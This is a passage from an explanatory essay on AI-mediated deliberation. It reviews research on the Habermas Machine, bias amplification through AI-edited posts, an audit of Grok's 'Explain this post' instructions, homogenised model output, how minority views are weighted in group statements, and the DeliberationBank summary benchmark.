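The population ends up slightly in favour, although the AI made only small edits and no individual had a new reason to change. The edits accumulate because each person responds to posts the AI has already tilted, and the AI then tilts that response too. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and never changes their mind.

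For populations like this one, they prove that the long-run shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}.$$

In the example the multiplier is 1.9. It rises to 4.7 if stubbornness falls to 0.1. If stubbornness rises to 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.6, and the network dampens the bias. People with settled views would barely move even if the text they read leaned heavily to one side, so the lack of movement on Brexit does not show that the statements about it were neutral.

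The simulations modelled adoption more realistically, with only some users having AI edit their posts. They used a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and based the edits on how gemma-3-12b-it had changed real texts. On abortion, the average opinion was initially against and became more favourable as the share of AI users grew. With 60 per cent of people using the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

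That figure is the largest ratio across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion, not a typical result, and it took up to 100 steps of mutual influence to reach. In the worked example, opinion has moved by 0.040 after two steps, little more than the one-off bias. Habermas Machine participants judge two rounds of drafts on a question and then stop, so a tilt has little time to compound. A permanent platform where the same people deliberate every week would be closer to what the model describes. Nobody has yet tested the amplification on real users.

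The shift was strongest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side. A shared model can therefore preserve a minority position as well as suppress one. Both outcomes depend on which side the model happens to favour, so neither is a better way to settle a dispute.

### A lean that one line of instructions can create

Which way a model leans can also depend on how an operator sets it up. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which users click to get background on a post from Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They ran X's published instructions five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Every answer contained three claims, and another language model classified the stance of all 1,170.

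For posts supporting abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims backed the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For anti-abortion posts, more than half of the claims backed the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than an abortion-rights post, with a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 38 points.

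The team then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The bias came mainly from the guideline to be "truthful and based" and to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, neither Grok's tendency to echo anti-abortion posts nor its smaller tendency to contradict the other posts was statistically significant. Grok leaned against abortion, whereas gemma-3-12b-it's edits in the simulations moved opinion in favour of it. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only abortion, so the audit provides little evidence about Grok's general politics.

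The audit is relevant to any mediator that runs on a general-purpose model with written instructions. One sentence in those instructions could bias the statements of every group that uses the system, and participants could not notice because they see only their own group's drafts. Organisers could at least publish the instructions, as X did, and let outsiders test them on matched sets of opinions from both sides.

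### How much model output resembles itself

A model can narrow a discussion by producing much the same text each time, even if it favours neither side. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested for this repetition using 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot use, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and compared them with a sentence encoder, which scores texts near 1 if they have nearly the same meaning and near 0 if they are unrelated.

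Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page. In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

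Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer's team therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs still scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

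A smaller effect remained after the criticism. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors for time in data from the original study, 90 per cent of the answers used a river, only 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. The answers were therefore heavily concentrated, but on one image rather than in the two clusters first described. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how varied people's answers would be.

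*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) compared models' rewriting with human originals. It also found that variety in writing complexity declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 across more than 300,000 Reddit stories, nearly 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts. Abstracts were already becoming more uniform before then, so the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

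They also ran a controlled test in which three models polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. The rewriting usually reduced the variance in complexity, in one case by half, but one model made the abstracts more varied when asked only to correct syntax and grammar. Meaning changed much less, as 87 per cent of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals. An AI mediator could therefore report participants' views correctly while making them all sound alike.

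Style can carry political signals, however. In separate tests, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' political affiliation from their writing. After a language model had rewritten the texts, the classifiers were less accurate and labelled more Republicans as Democrats. If readers pick up the same cues, a conservative's argument may no longer sound conservative to her in a group statement, even if its content is preserved.

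### Where narrowing could enter a mediator

The sixteen drafts in each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections may contain far fewer ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues count ideas with an effective number:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of texts that express idea $k$. If thirteen of sixteen drafts propose the same compromise and the other three each propose something different, $N$ is about 2. The Schulze method prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but it cannot elect a draft that the model never wrote.

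Unusual drafts are the most likely to be missing. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of building any given draft around Ellen's point that the law treats 18 as the start of adulthood. The chance that at least one draft does so is 15 per cent with 16 drafts and 47 per cent with 64. If the chance per draft is 5 per cent, those figures rise to 56 and 96 per cent.

Changing the instructions might make a model's answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried asking for unexpected metaphors or telling the model to avoid whatever most models would write. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase was not statistically reliable. These results are for metaphors, whereas a mediator bases its drafts on five people's paragraphs. This may make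 drafts more varied from group to group, but it could also make the drafts for any one group more alike. The main *Science* article does not report how varied the drafts were, so the idea that mediators offer too few real alternatives is an inference from other tasks.

The reward model could also filter out unusual views. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers and compared them with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models used as judges. The scores tracked the average human rating less well for answers that people disagreed on. Part of this difference may be statistical, since an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary widely.

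The Habermas Machine's reward model uses each person's own paragraph, which should help with unusual participants, but it has few examples to learn from when their opinion was rare in its training data. The main article gives no separate error rate for such people. Other researchers could use the public data to train a similar model, sort participants by how far their opinions were from the rest of the sample, and check whether its predictions get worse with distance.

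## Measuring minority views in small-group statements

Even if the drafts shown to a group are similar, each may include some of the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues tried to determine whether the winning statement did by analysing its text, a separate question from whether minority positions gained supporters. They estimated a minority weight, the share that dissenters' opinions contribute to the stance of a group statement. Minorities had a weight in line with their numbers in first statements and a somewhat higher weight in revised ones. This is the main evidence that the Habermas Machine does not suppress dissent, but its strength depends on how the team calculated the weight.

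### From paragraphs to a minority weight

The sentence encoder, Sentence-T5, turns each opinion and group statement into a vector of 768 numbers. It does the same for two short templates on each question. For a question about tax, one template is a plain yes to higher taxes and the other a plain no. The line between the two template vectors is the position axis.

The next step is to project every text onto that line, which means finding the point on the line closest to the text's vector. On a scale where the "no" template scores 0 and the "yes" template scores 1, a text with vector $x$ scores

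$$s(x) = \frac{(x - v_{\text{no}})\cdot(v_{\text{yes}} - v_{\text{no}})}{\lVert v_{\text{yes}} - v_{\text{no}}\rVert^2}.$$

The projection discards everything at right angles to the line between the "no" and "yes" templates. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with the "no" template at (0, 0), the "yes" template at (2, 0) and an opinion at (1.6, 3). The opinion would score 0.8, because 1.6 is four-fifths of the way from 0 to 2, and the 3 would make no difference. With 768 numbers, the discarded part probably includes most of what a text conveys about tone and reasons.

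The team then identified the minority in each group by which side of neutral members' ratings fell on before the discussion. Here are invented scores for the voting-age group.

| Member | Position (1 to 7) | Score of written opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | 7 | 0.9 |
| Bill | 6 | 0.8 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0.7 |
| Dev | 3 | 0.4 |
| Ellen | 2 | 0.2 |

The majority's average is 0.8 and the minority's is 0.3. Suppose the first group statement scores 0.6. If $w$ is the minority weight, then

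$$0.6 = 0.3w + 0.8(1-w),$$

which gives $w = 0.4$. Dev and Ellen are two of the five members, so the statement gives them exactly their share. If the revised statement scores 0.55, the weight rises to 0.5.

A figure for one group would be very unreliable, so Tessler and colleagues pooled groups with the same split, such as one dissenter among five. For each split, they fitted a weight for every member's opinion, with the weights adding up to 1, then summed the minority members' weights. They published the average across the splits.

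### What the weights came to

Minority members made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques (standard error 0.03, 95 per cent interval roughly 0.30 to 0.42). According to the team, the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision answers the objections. Since participants generally preferred the revised text, it does not seem to have lost the majority's support.

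The increase of 0.07 is small, about a third of one member's equal share in a group of five. In the invented group, it would move the statement by 0.035 on a scale where the two sides' averages are 0.5 apart. The summary in *Science* says that the machine "prominently incorporated dissenting voices", which is a strong description of a shift that size.

The explanation about critiques also depends on a comparison between first and revised statements, which the main article does not report. The published t-value of 2.64 fits a test of the revised weight against the minority's 29 per cent share of members, but not a test against the weight in first statements, which is also estimated with error. The same groups produced both sets of statements, so a paired comparison would have been the natural way to check whether critiques raised the weight.

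Tessler and colleagues also found that 96 per cent of group statements scored within the range of their members' opinions, and took this as a sign of compromise. This is a weak test, because the opinions in the invented group run from 0.2 to 0.9, and a statement scoring 0.88 would pass even though it is further towards "yes" than the majority's average. A mediator that just copied Amira's paragraph would also pass every time.

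The average of 0.29 could hide very different treatment of lone dissenters and pairs. If every group had five members and nobody was neutral, an average minority of 29 per cent would mean that about 55 per cent of the divided groups had one dissenter and 45 per cent had two. Weights of 0.20 for lone dissenters and 0.40 for pairs would produce the reported average, but so would weights of 0.10 and 0.52, which would give lone dissenters only half their share. The team estimated each split separately, but the main article gives only the average.

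Groups with the same split can also differ. If half of all dissenting pairs had no influence and the other half had a weight of 0.8, the average would be 0.4, which looks fair. The standard error describes the precision of the average, not how much groups vary around it. A count of the groups whose statement scored at or beyond the majority's average would help, even though scores for single groups are noisy.

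### Errors in the scores

The correlation between opinion scores and stated positions is only 0.64. Some of the mismatch may come from people who write more cautiously than they rate, but some is surely encoder error, which affects the minority weight in an odd way.

Suppose the scores were pure noise. The best-fitting mix would then be a plain average of all five members' scores, because averaging cancels out most of the noise. A plain average gives two dissenters out of five a weight of exactly 0.4. A measure that had detected nothing about anyone's stance would therefore report perfect proportionality. When the scores are only partly noise, and the noise is random and equally large for every member, the estimate lies between the true weight and the minority's share of members:

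$$\hat{w} = \lambda w + (1-\lambda)h.$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the estimated weight, $w$ is the true weight, $h$ is the minority's share of members, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no error.

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a measured weight of 0.36 for the revised statements corresponds to a true weight of about 0.43, so the revisions may have favoured minorities more than the article reports. The result for first statements becomes less reassuring, because any departure from proportionality would appear at only half its real size. If the estimate for first statements is about as precise as the one for revised statements, the true weight could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.41. But the scores must contain some information about stance, because otherwise the revised figure would probably have stayed at the headcount too.

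Encoders also make systematic errors, because they respond to wording as well as stance. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, measured the problem on 11 datasets from deliberation surveys and platforms. They checked whether an encoder placed a participant's own text closer to a statement the participant had rated more favourably than to one rated less favourably. Sentence-T5-XL, from the same family of encoders that Tessler's team used, was right 65.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Blair's team then had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' texts, one that kept the stance but changed the words and one that kept most of the words but reversed the stance. Accuracy on these pairs fell to 48.3 per cent.

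That figure is for plain similarity between whole vectors. The position axis discards most of each vector, which may remove much of the misleading wording. When Blair and colleagues learned a projection for each topic from participants' votes, accuracy on the rewritten pairs rose to 81.1 per cent, so the encoder evidently does register stance. But their projection kept twenty dimensions, and accuracy was lower with only one, which is all the position axis has. Tessler's team also derived that axis from two template sentences instead of learning it from votes.

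Blair and colleagues did not test a line of that kind, so the two percentages only suggest how good or bad it might be. Researchers could easily check this directly by reversing the stance of real group statements, changing as few words as possible, and measuring how far the scores move. If the scores hardly move, a statement that borrows one side's phrases could score close to that side without taking its position.

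### Two statements with the same score

A perfect encoder would still leave a problem, because a text can land midway between "yes" and "no" for different reasons. Suppose both of these invented statements score 0.6:

> Three of us would lower the voting age to 16. Two of us would not, one because schools teach too little about politics and the other because the law treats 18 as the start of adulthood.

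> The voting age is an important question. Any reform should value what young people contribute and make sure that new voters are ready for the responsibility.

Both statements have a minority weight of 0.4. A stranger who read the first would know that the group disagreed, how it split and what each dissenter objected to. The second contains no objections, and Amira and Ellen could both sign it without discovering that they disagree. If ambiguous statements win fewer strong endorsements, as Dong and colleagues found, the machine may seldom choose statements like the second. The minority weight cannot be used to check this, because it is the same for both kinds of statement.

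Dissent can also survive as a concession. In the compulsory-voting session from the LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine*, the winning first draft opposed the policy but acknowledged that it might have benefits. A reader would learn that the policy has possible benefits, but not that a member of the group supports it. The draft also proposed raising turnout by other means, which has no obvious place on a scale from compulsory to optional voting. Tessler and colleagues themselves call the measure "imperfect" in their 2026 essay because common ground often involves a new synthesis and not just a mixture of the original opinions. The explainer calls the analysis "pretty ad hoc" but agrees that developers will need some way to demonstrate neutrality before anyone uses such a system where trust is low or the stakes are high.

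Position scores also don't measure whose reasons reached the text. A real statement by the machine's predecessor shows why this matters. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) prints three opinions on whether to lower speed limits. One person, plainly in favour, mentioned pollution, fuel efficiency, particles from worn tyres and road deaths. Another was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, reduced. The third thought the limits were mainly fine.

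The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate. It recommended stricter enforcement near schools and teaching drivers how speeding wastes fuel and pollutes the air. The reasons given by the supporter of lower limits appeared only as an argument for educating drivers. The statement did not mention that anyone wanted lower limits, although one person did and another partly did. A count of reasons would therefore give the supporter a generous share of the statement, even though it barely reflected their stance.

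The study's definition of a minority also misses people who agree with the majority for a different reason. The measure counts Bill as part of the majority because he is on its side, even though he is the only member whose case rests on making voting a habit. A mediator could drop his reason from every draft without changing the minority weight.

### What outside readers saw

People can judge some of what an encoder misses. In the human-mediator experiment, five raters from an outside pool of 155 scored each statement on nine qualities. Their scores for the machine's and the human mediators' statements did not differ significantly on whether the minority's view was present or how polarising the text was. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative (P = 0.001), less illogical (P = 0.022), better at capturing the majority's view (P = 0.037) and less likely to represent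 the writer's own opinion (P = 0.028).

Only the result for clarity and informativeness remains significant after correction for nine tests, so the evidence that the machine serves majorities better than a human writer does is weak. The ratings provide no evidence of an advantage for minorities. The summary in *Science* is more favourable, reporting that outside judges rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness". But the raters found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group, so the closest support in the full article is the finding about the writer's own opinion.

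The human writers were amateurs and may have left out dissenting views about as often as the machine did, so the lack of a significant difference does not mean that minorities did well. The task with human mediators also had no critique phase, so the raters compared only first statements. The claim that revised statements give minorities more than their share depends entirely on the encoder. A panel could check this claim by reading revised statements without the original opinions and trying to work out what each dissenter objected to.

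### Leaving someone's opinion out

Another way to test whether an opinion affects a group statement is to withhold it from the model and see whether its author agrees less with the result. Bakker and colleagues did this with the predecessor model. All five members of a group wrote opinions, but the team sometimes gave the model only three or four of them, without telling the group. All five members then rated their agreement with the resulting statement. For each such statement, the team compared the median agreement of the included members with that of the excluded members.

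Excluded members agreed less with the statement, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality only 0.10 points lower (interval −0.05 to 0.25). The gap in agreement was significantly larger than the gap in quality ratings (t = 2.94, P = 0.0036).

The team tested whether the model tailored its statements to the group or just wrote agreeable text that would please anyone. The results suggest that it tailored them. The test also did not rely on the encoder, because the people who wrote the opinions judged the statements. If the team chose whom to leave out without regard to their views, the results show that including someone's written opinion makes a statement more acceptable to that person.

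The average fall of 0.47 points in excluded members' agreement does not show how much a minority's paragraph counts, because those members could have been in the majority or the minority. About half of the questions in these groups had no dissenter, and someone left out of a unanimous group probably lost little, since others would have made much the same case. The average may therefore understate the effect of exclusion on a person with an unusual view. If one excluded member in four held a view that nobody else had expressed, and only those members were affected, their agreement would have to fall by almost two points to produce the average.

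Bakker and colleagues also recorded the rating given by the least satisfied member of each group. Their full model beat the simpler versions on this measure as well as on the average rating. In 40.8 per cent of rounds on questions that had divided the group, the model produced at least one statement that every member agreed with to some degree. Dissenters were therefore often willing to endorse a joint text, but the speed-limit statement shows how much of a person's view such a text can omit. They warn that somebody might present a consensus as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority.

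Researchers could apply the exclusion test directly to minorities by leaving out a lone dissenter in some groups and a member of the majority in others, then comparing how far each one's agreement fell. If the dissenter's agreement barely changed, the mediator had probably been making little use of the dissenting opinion. The Habermas Machine study ran a similar experiment with critiques, but it withheld everyone's critiques together, so it cannot show whether the minority's critiques in particular changed the text.

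## Minority coverage in summaries of hundreds of opinions

A public consultation can bring in hundreds of comments, and officials who condense them with a language model get a summary that no contributor has voted on. Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of how minority views fare in such summaries, reported in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025, revised 2026). They found that language models consistently represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. This seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine results, where minorities got at least their proportional share of the group statement.

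### How the benchmark scores a summary

Zhu and colleagues built a dataset, DeliberationBank, from ten questions. Five asked people to take a side on a policy, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five language models then summarised samples of these 3,000 opinions, producing 750 summaries.

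Another 4,500 people rated the summaries, with six raters per summary. Each rater first wrote their own opinion, then scored a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how much it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. None of the raters had contributed to the summaries, so their ratings measure how well a summary of other people's opinions satisfies someone with a given view.

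The team used these ratings to train a judge, a small language model that predicts them. It takes in the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each quality. A rating $r$ on the five-point scale becomes

$$y = \frac{r+1}{8},$$

so a 1 becomes 0.25, a 5 becomes 0.75, and each point is worth 0.125. The spare room at both ends is for the comparison task, whose scores ran from −1 to 7.

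The team trained the judge on ratings from 3,600 people and tested it on ratings from the other 900. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores correlated with theirs at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the other models were given only instructions. With five worked examples, GPT-5 reached 0.37 on representativeness, against the judge's 0.47. The judge also does much worse on unfamiliar topics. Its correlation on representativeness fell to 0.20 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, so organisers could not assume its scores would be reliable for their own consultation.

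For the main benchmark, 18 models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, and the judge compared each summary with every opinion it was based on. The average over the four qualities ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores improved as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. The models were told to write an overall summary and to use percentages instead of head counts, but the prompt did not mention minority views. The results therefore show what models do by default, and a better prompt might change them.

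### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect, and how AI had changed people's lives. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question together.

Under one definition, participants counted as the minority if they said in the survey that their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Everyone else, including the unsure, counted as the majority. Some who said so were probably mistaken, and others may have been right about the country but in the majority among the 1,000 participants.

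The other definition was based on how unusual a text was. A sentence encoder turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers. The team sorted the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics, then calculated a local outlier factor for each text within its group, which compares how crowded the space is around the text with how crowded it is around its 20 nearest neighbours. If a text is typically 0.6 away from its neighbours, and they are typically 0.2 away from theirs, its surroundings are a third as crowded and its factor is about 3. A text in the middle of an even cluster scores about 1. For tariffs, the minority was the 10% of texts with the highest factors in each stance group, so there would be a minority even if everyone had written much the same thing.

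The table shows how much lower the minority's average representativeness score was.

| Who counts as the minority | Tariffs | AI and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People who say their view differs from most | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Texts unusual for their stance or topic | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| A random subset, for comparison | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

When the team applied the second definition to all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each, the average gap was 0.036.

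The two definitions of a minority mostly identify different people. Of those who met at least one, only about 9 per cent on tariffs and 10 per cent on AI met both. Two small groups would seldom overlap much anyway. If the paper's "intersection rate" is a share of all participants, about 18 people belonged to both minorities on tariffs, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Feeling outnumbered therefore barely predicts whether a person has written something unusual.

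In the paper's examples, one person who thought they held a minority view was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, which is close to what many others wrote. Another felt alone in valuing AI as a place to talk about post-traumatic stress without judgement, although emotional support was a common theme. A third person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and a fourth used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither of these last two thought their view was a minority one.

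Developers who claim that their system retains minorities therefore need to say which minorities they mean. A summary could include the argument about race and still leave people who feel outnumbered thinking it was written for someone else. Another could reassure those people by acknowledging doubt and isolation, yet omit every rare argument. Some omissions also matter more than others. Policymakers lose little by not hearing about the kombucha, but an unusual objection to a policy may be the one they most need to hear.

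The Habermas Machine study defined the minority by stance, unlike either of these definitions. In the voting-age group, Dev and Ellen are the minority because they oppose the change. Ellen would not count under the first definition if she assumed that most of the country agreed with her. Bill supports votes at 16 for a reason that nobody else gave, so in a larger group he might count as a minority only under the second definition. The tariff survey recorded each person's stance, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how well the summaries represented the smaller side, which would have been the easiest figure to compare with the small-group results.

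### How large the gaps are

A gap of 0.08 equals 0.64 of a point on the five-point rating scale. This is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, so a self-described minority member on tariffs could lose about as much as they would from a switch to a far weaker model. The other gaps equal between 0.16 and 0.32 of a point. An average loss of a quarter of a point might mean that everyone in the minority felt slightly less well represented, or that one person in eight lost two full points and the rest lost nothing, which would be more serious.

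The judge's limited accuracy adds to the uncertainty. Its predictions account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of representativeness. Random errors mostly cancel out over a hundred or more opinions, but a systematic error would not. For example, the judge may give unusual texts low scores whatever the summary contains, because it relies partly on shared wording. The random subsets cannot rule this out, since most of their texts are ordinary. They show only that comparing a small group with a large one does not create a gap by itself.

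Every model's average gap on the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040, even though the models ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence of a universal tendency in language models, but the same judge scored every model, so a bias in the judge could also explain the similar gaps.

The team could check this with existing data, because each of the 4,500 raters wrote an opinion and rated a summary. It could identify the most unusual tenth of those opinions and compare their writers' ratings with everyone else's, without using the judge. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, a gap of 0.3 points between the two groups would be roughly six times its standard error, and so easy to detect. The paper does not report this comparison.

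Even a real gap in scores would not necessarily be unfair. Suppose 80 per cent of contributors expect tariffs to do harm. An accurate summary will say so and spend most of its length on their reasons. The other 20 per cent will probably feel less well represented, even if the summary states their case correctly. Equal scores might require giving small groups much more than their share of the text. Whether that would be right depends on what the summary is for. Officials looking for objections they have missed would want it, but those gauging public support might not.

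Complete omission is a clearer failure, and auditors can look for it directly. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) includes an audit of a summary that an algorithm made by selecting existing statements. The researchers sorted the statements into topics by hand. The summary contained nothing on infrastructure and transit, which accounted for 21 per cent of the input. Urban planning and the environment filled half the summary but accounted for only 16 per cent of the input. Omission can therefore be a risk for common topics as well as eccentric opinions. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, proposes a more general audit based on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics used to measure how much one distribution would have to change to match another.

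The revised version of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no consistent advantage for any position in the list. An earlier abstract had reported that the order of the opinions affected the summaries, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites the study for that claim.

### Why minorities seem to do better in small groups

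Participants can object to the Habermas Machine's statements but not to the DeliberationBank summaries. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine over-weighted minorities only after the critiques. The critique round is the only explanation for the conflicting results that anyone has tested, because the team measured statements from the same groups before and after it. It can account for only part of the difference, though, because the first statements already weighted minorities in proportion to their numbers.

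Group size may also affect minority coverage. One person supplies a fifth of the material in a group of five but almost none in a group of a thousand, and a short summary cannot include every argument. Nobody seems to have measured minority coverage while changing only the number of opinions. Tessler and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to much larger and more diverse groups, and Chooi and colleagues note that even in small groups, the minority's influence holds only on average. The gap for unusual texts was about the same with 300 opinions as with 1,000, which is weak evidence that coverage doesn't keep getting worse as numbers grow. It could still worsen between 5 and 300. Zhu and colleagues could test this, since the benchmark already includes summaries of as few as 10 opinions.

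The two studies also measured different things, and both results could be true of the same text. Suppose a summary reports that 70 per cent of people expect tariffs to do harm and 30 per cent expect them to help, then gives the three most common reasons on each side. It would score well on a measure of stance. But it would leave out the argument of the person who wrote about race, so the judge would probably give it a low score for that person.

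*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that models can identify stance correctly yet handle arguments quite differently from one another. Four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. All four identified support or opposition correctly in 93 to 96 per cent of a sample that people had checked. But GPT-5.4 found an average of 237 themes and Mistral Medium only 137, and the models' lists shared very few labels. Some of this mismatch is only in wording, since the comparison treated "cost" and "expense" as separate themes.

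Najera and colleagues also gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by experts. The deepest disagreements between models disappeared, but the researchers argue that the list suppressed them without resolving them. An argument that fits none of the categories has to go under one anyway, and may then be overlooked. The models only sorted comments in these exercises, so the results do not show how a written summary would treat the same arguments.

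The systems also differ in what they optimise for. In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, a lone dissenter has one of five votes, whereas a summary of a thousand comments generated in one pass needs no one's approval. To separate these explanations, researchers could draw groups of 5, 50 and 500 from the tariff opinions, with the same share of supporters in each, and produce statements with and without a critique round and with and without the simulated election. The contributors themselves would then rate the statements.

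Tessler and colleagues suggest a way to keep groups small while including many people. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level, so someone whose point had disappeared could see at which level it was lost.

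A thinly spread minority might still be poorly represented. If 3 per cent of residents hold a view and are seated at random, about 26 of the 100 tables will have at least one of them, and usually only one. If half of these tables' statements keep the point, 13 statements will carry it into the next stage, or about one in each cluster of ten. It will again be a lone view there, and could be dropped in the second or third round of merging. Seating people with unusual views together would help them at the first stage, but organisers would have to know who they were. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

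### Newer models and attempts to close the gap

The models in DeliberationBank date from 2025 or earlier. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the same test on models released in 2026. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the most themes in the study by Najera and colleagues, but a model that produces more themes could still leave the rare ones out of a summary.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates Swiss lawmakers from legislative records, groups them into clusters by their views, and measures the share of clusters that a text covers, so a small cluster counts as much as a large one. On 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, short statements written by a language model generally covered more of a party's internal range of views than the party's own press release did, though the advantage varied between parties. Parties usually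 write press releases to look united, so these are easy to beat on coverage. Simulated lawmakers also did the rating, so the result shows little about whether real dissenters would feel represented.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that fairness constraints may improve minority coverage and that developers could use their judge as a reward model, but they test neither idea. Using the judge this way would be risky if it does mark down unusual opinions, because training would give the summariser little reward for including them.

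The remedies researchers have tested come from related tasks. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to count how many texts took each side before summarising sets of 30 political tweets or 8 product reviews. The effects were small and mixed. For GPT-4o Mini, also prompted to reason step by step, counting first reduced the rate of unfair summaries from about 55 to 51 per cent in one set of tests. With a plain prompt, counting first raised the rate for a small Llama model from 57 to 62 per cent, perhaps because small models count badly. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that prompting brought only marginal gains when models summarised a political perspective from several documents. Training models on their own higher-ranked outputs improved both coverage and faithfulness.

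When there is too much text to summarise at once, another option is to choose the input more carefully. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) sorted reviews and political posts by topic, sentiment and emotion, then drew a balanced sample for the model to summarise. This covered more topics than a random sample. The paper leaves minority viewpoints to future work, and a sample balanced by topic could still miss an unusual argument within a common topic.

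*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separates combining opinions from writing the summary. The system records what each critic thought of a film's plot, script, pacing and so on, then calculates the overall description that differs least from all the critics' views taken together. A language model then writes that description up as prose. This handled disagreement more consistently across models than leaving the whole task to the language model, although some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well without it.

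The method makes the combining step visible, but it does not necessarily protect minority views. If seven out of ten critics like the plot, three would disagree with a verdict of "good" and seven would disagree with "bad". A system that picks the verdict with the fewest disagreements will therefore choose "good", and the model that writes the summary will receive no record of the other three opinions.

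## Voting rules that protect minorities when one statement is chosen

The evidence so far on how group statements treat minorities consists of averages, which can look fair even if some groups' statements ignore dissenters entirely. Chooi and colleagues, computer scientists at Harvard and Cornell, want a guarantee that holds in every group, whatever its members think. They would build it into the aggregation rule, the last step of the mediator's simulated election. They argue that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground.

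### Why the Schulze method favours majorities

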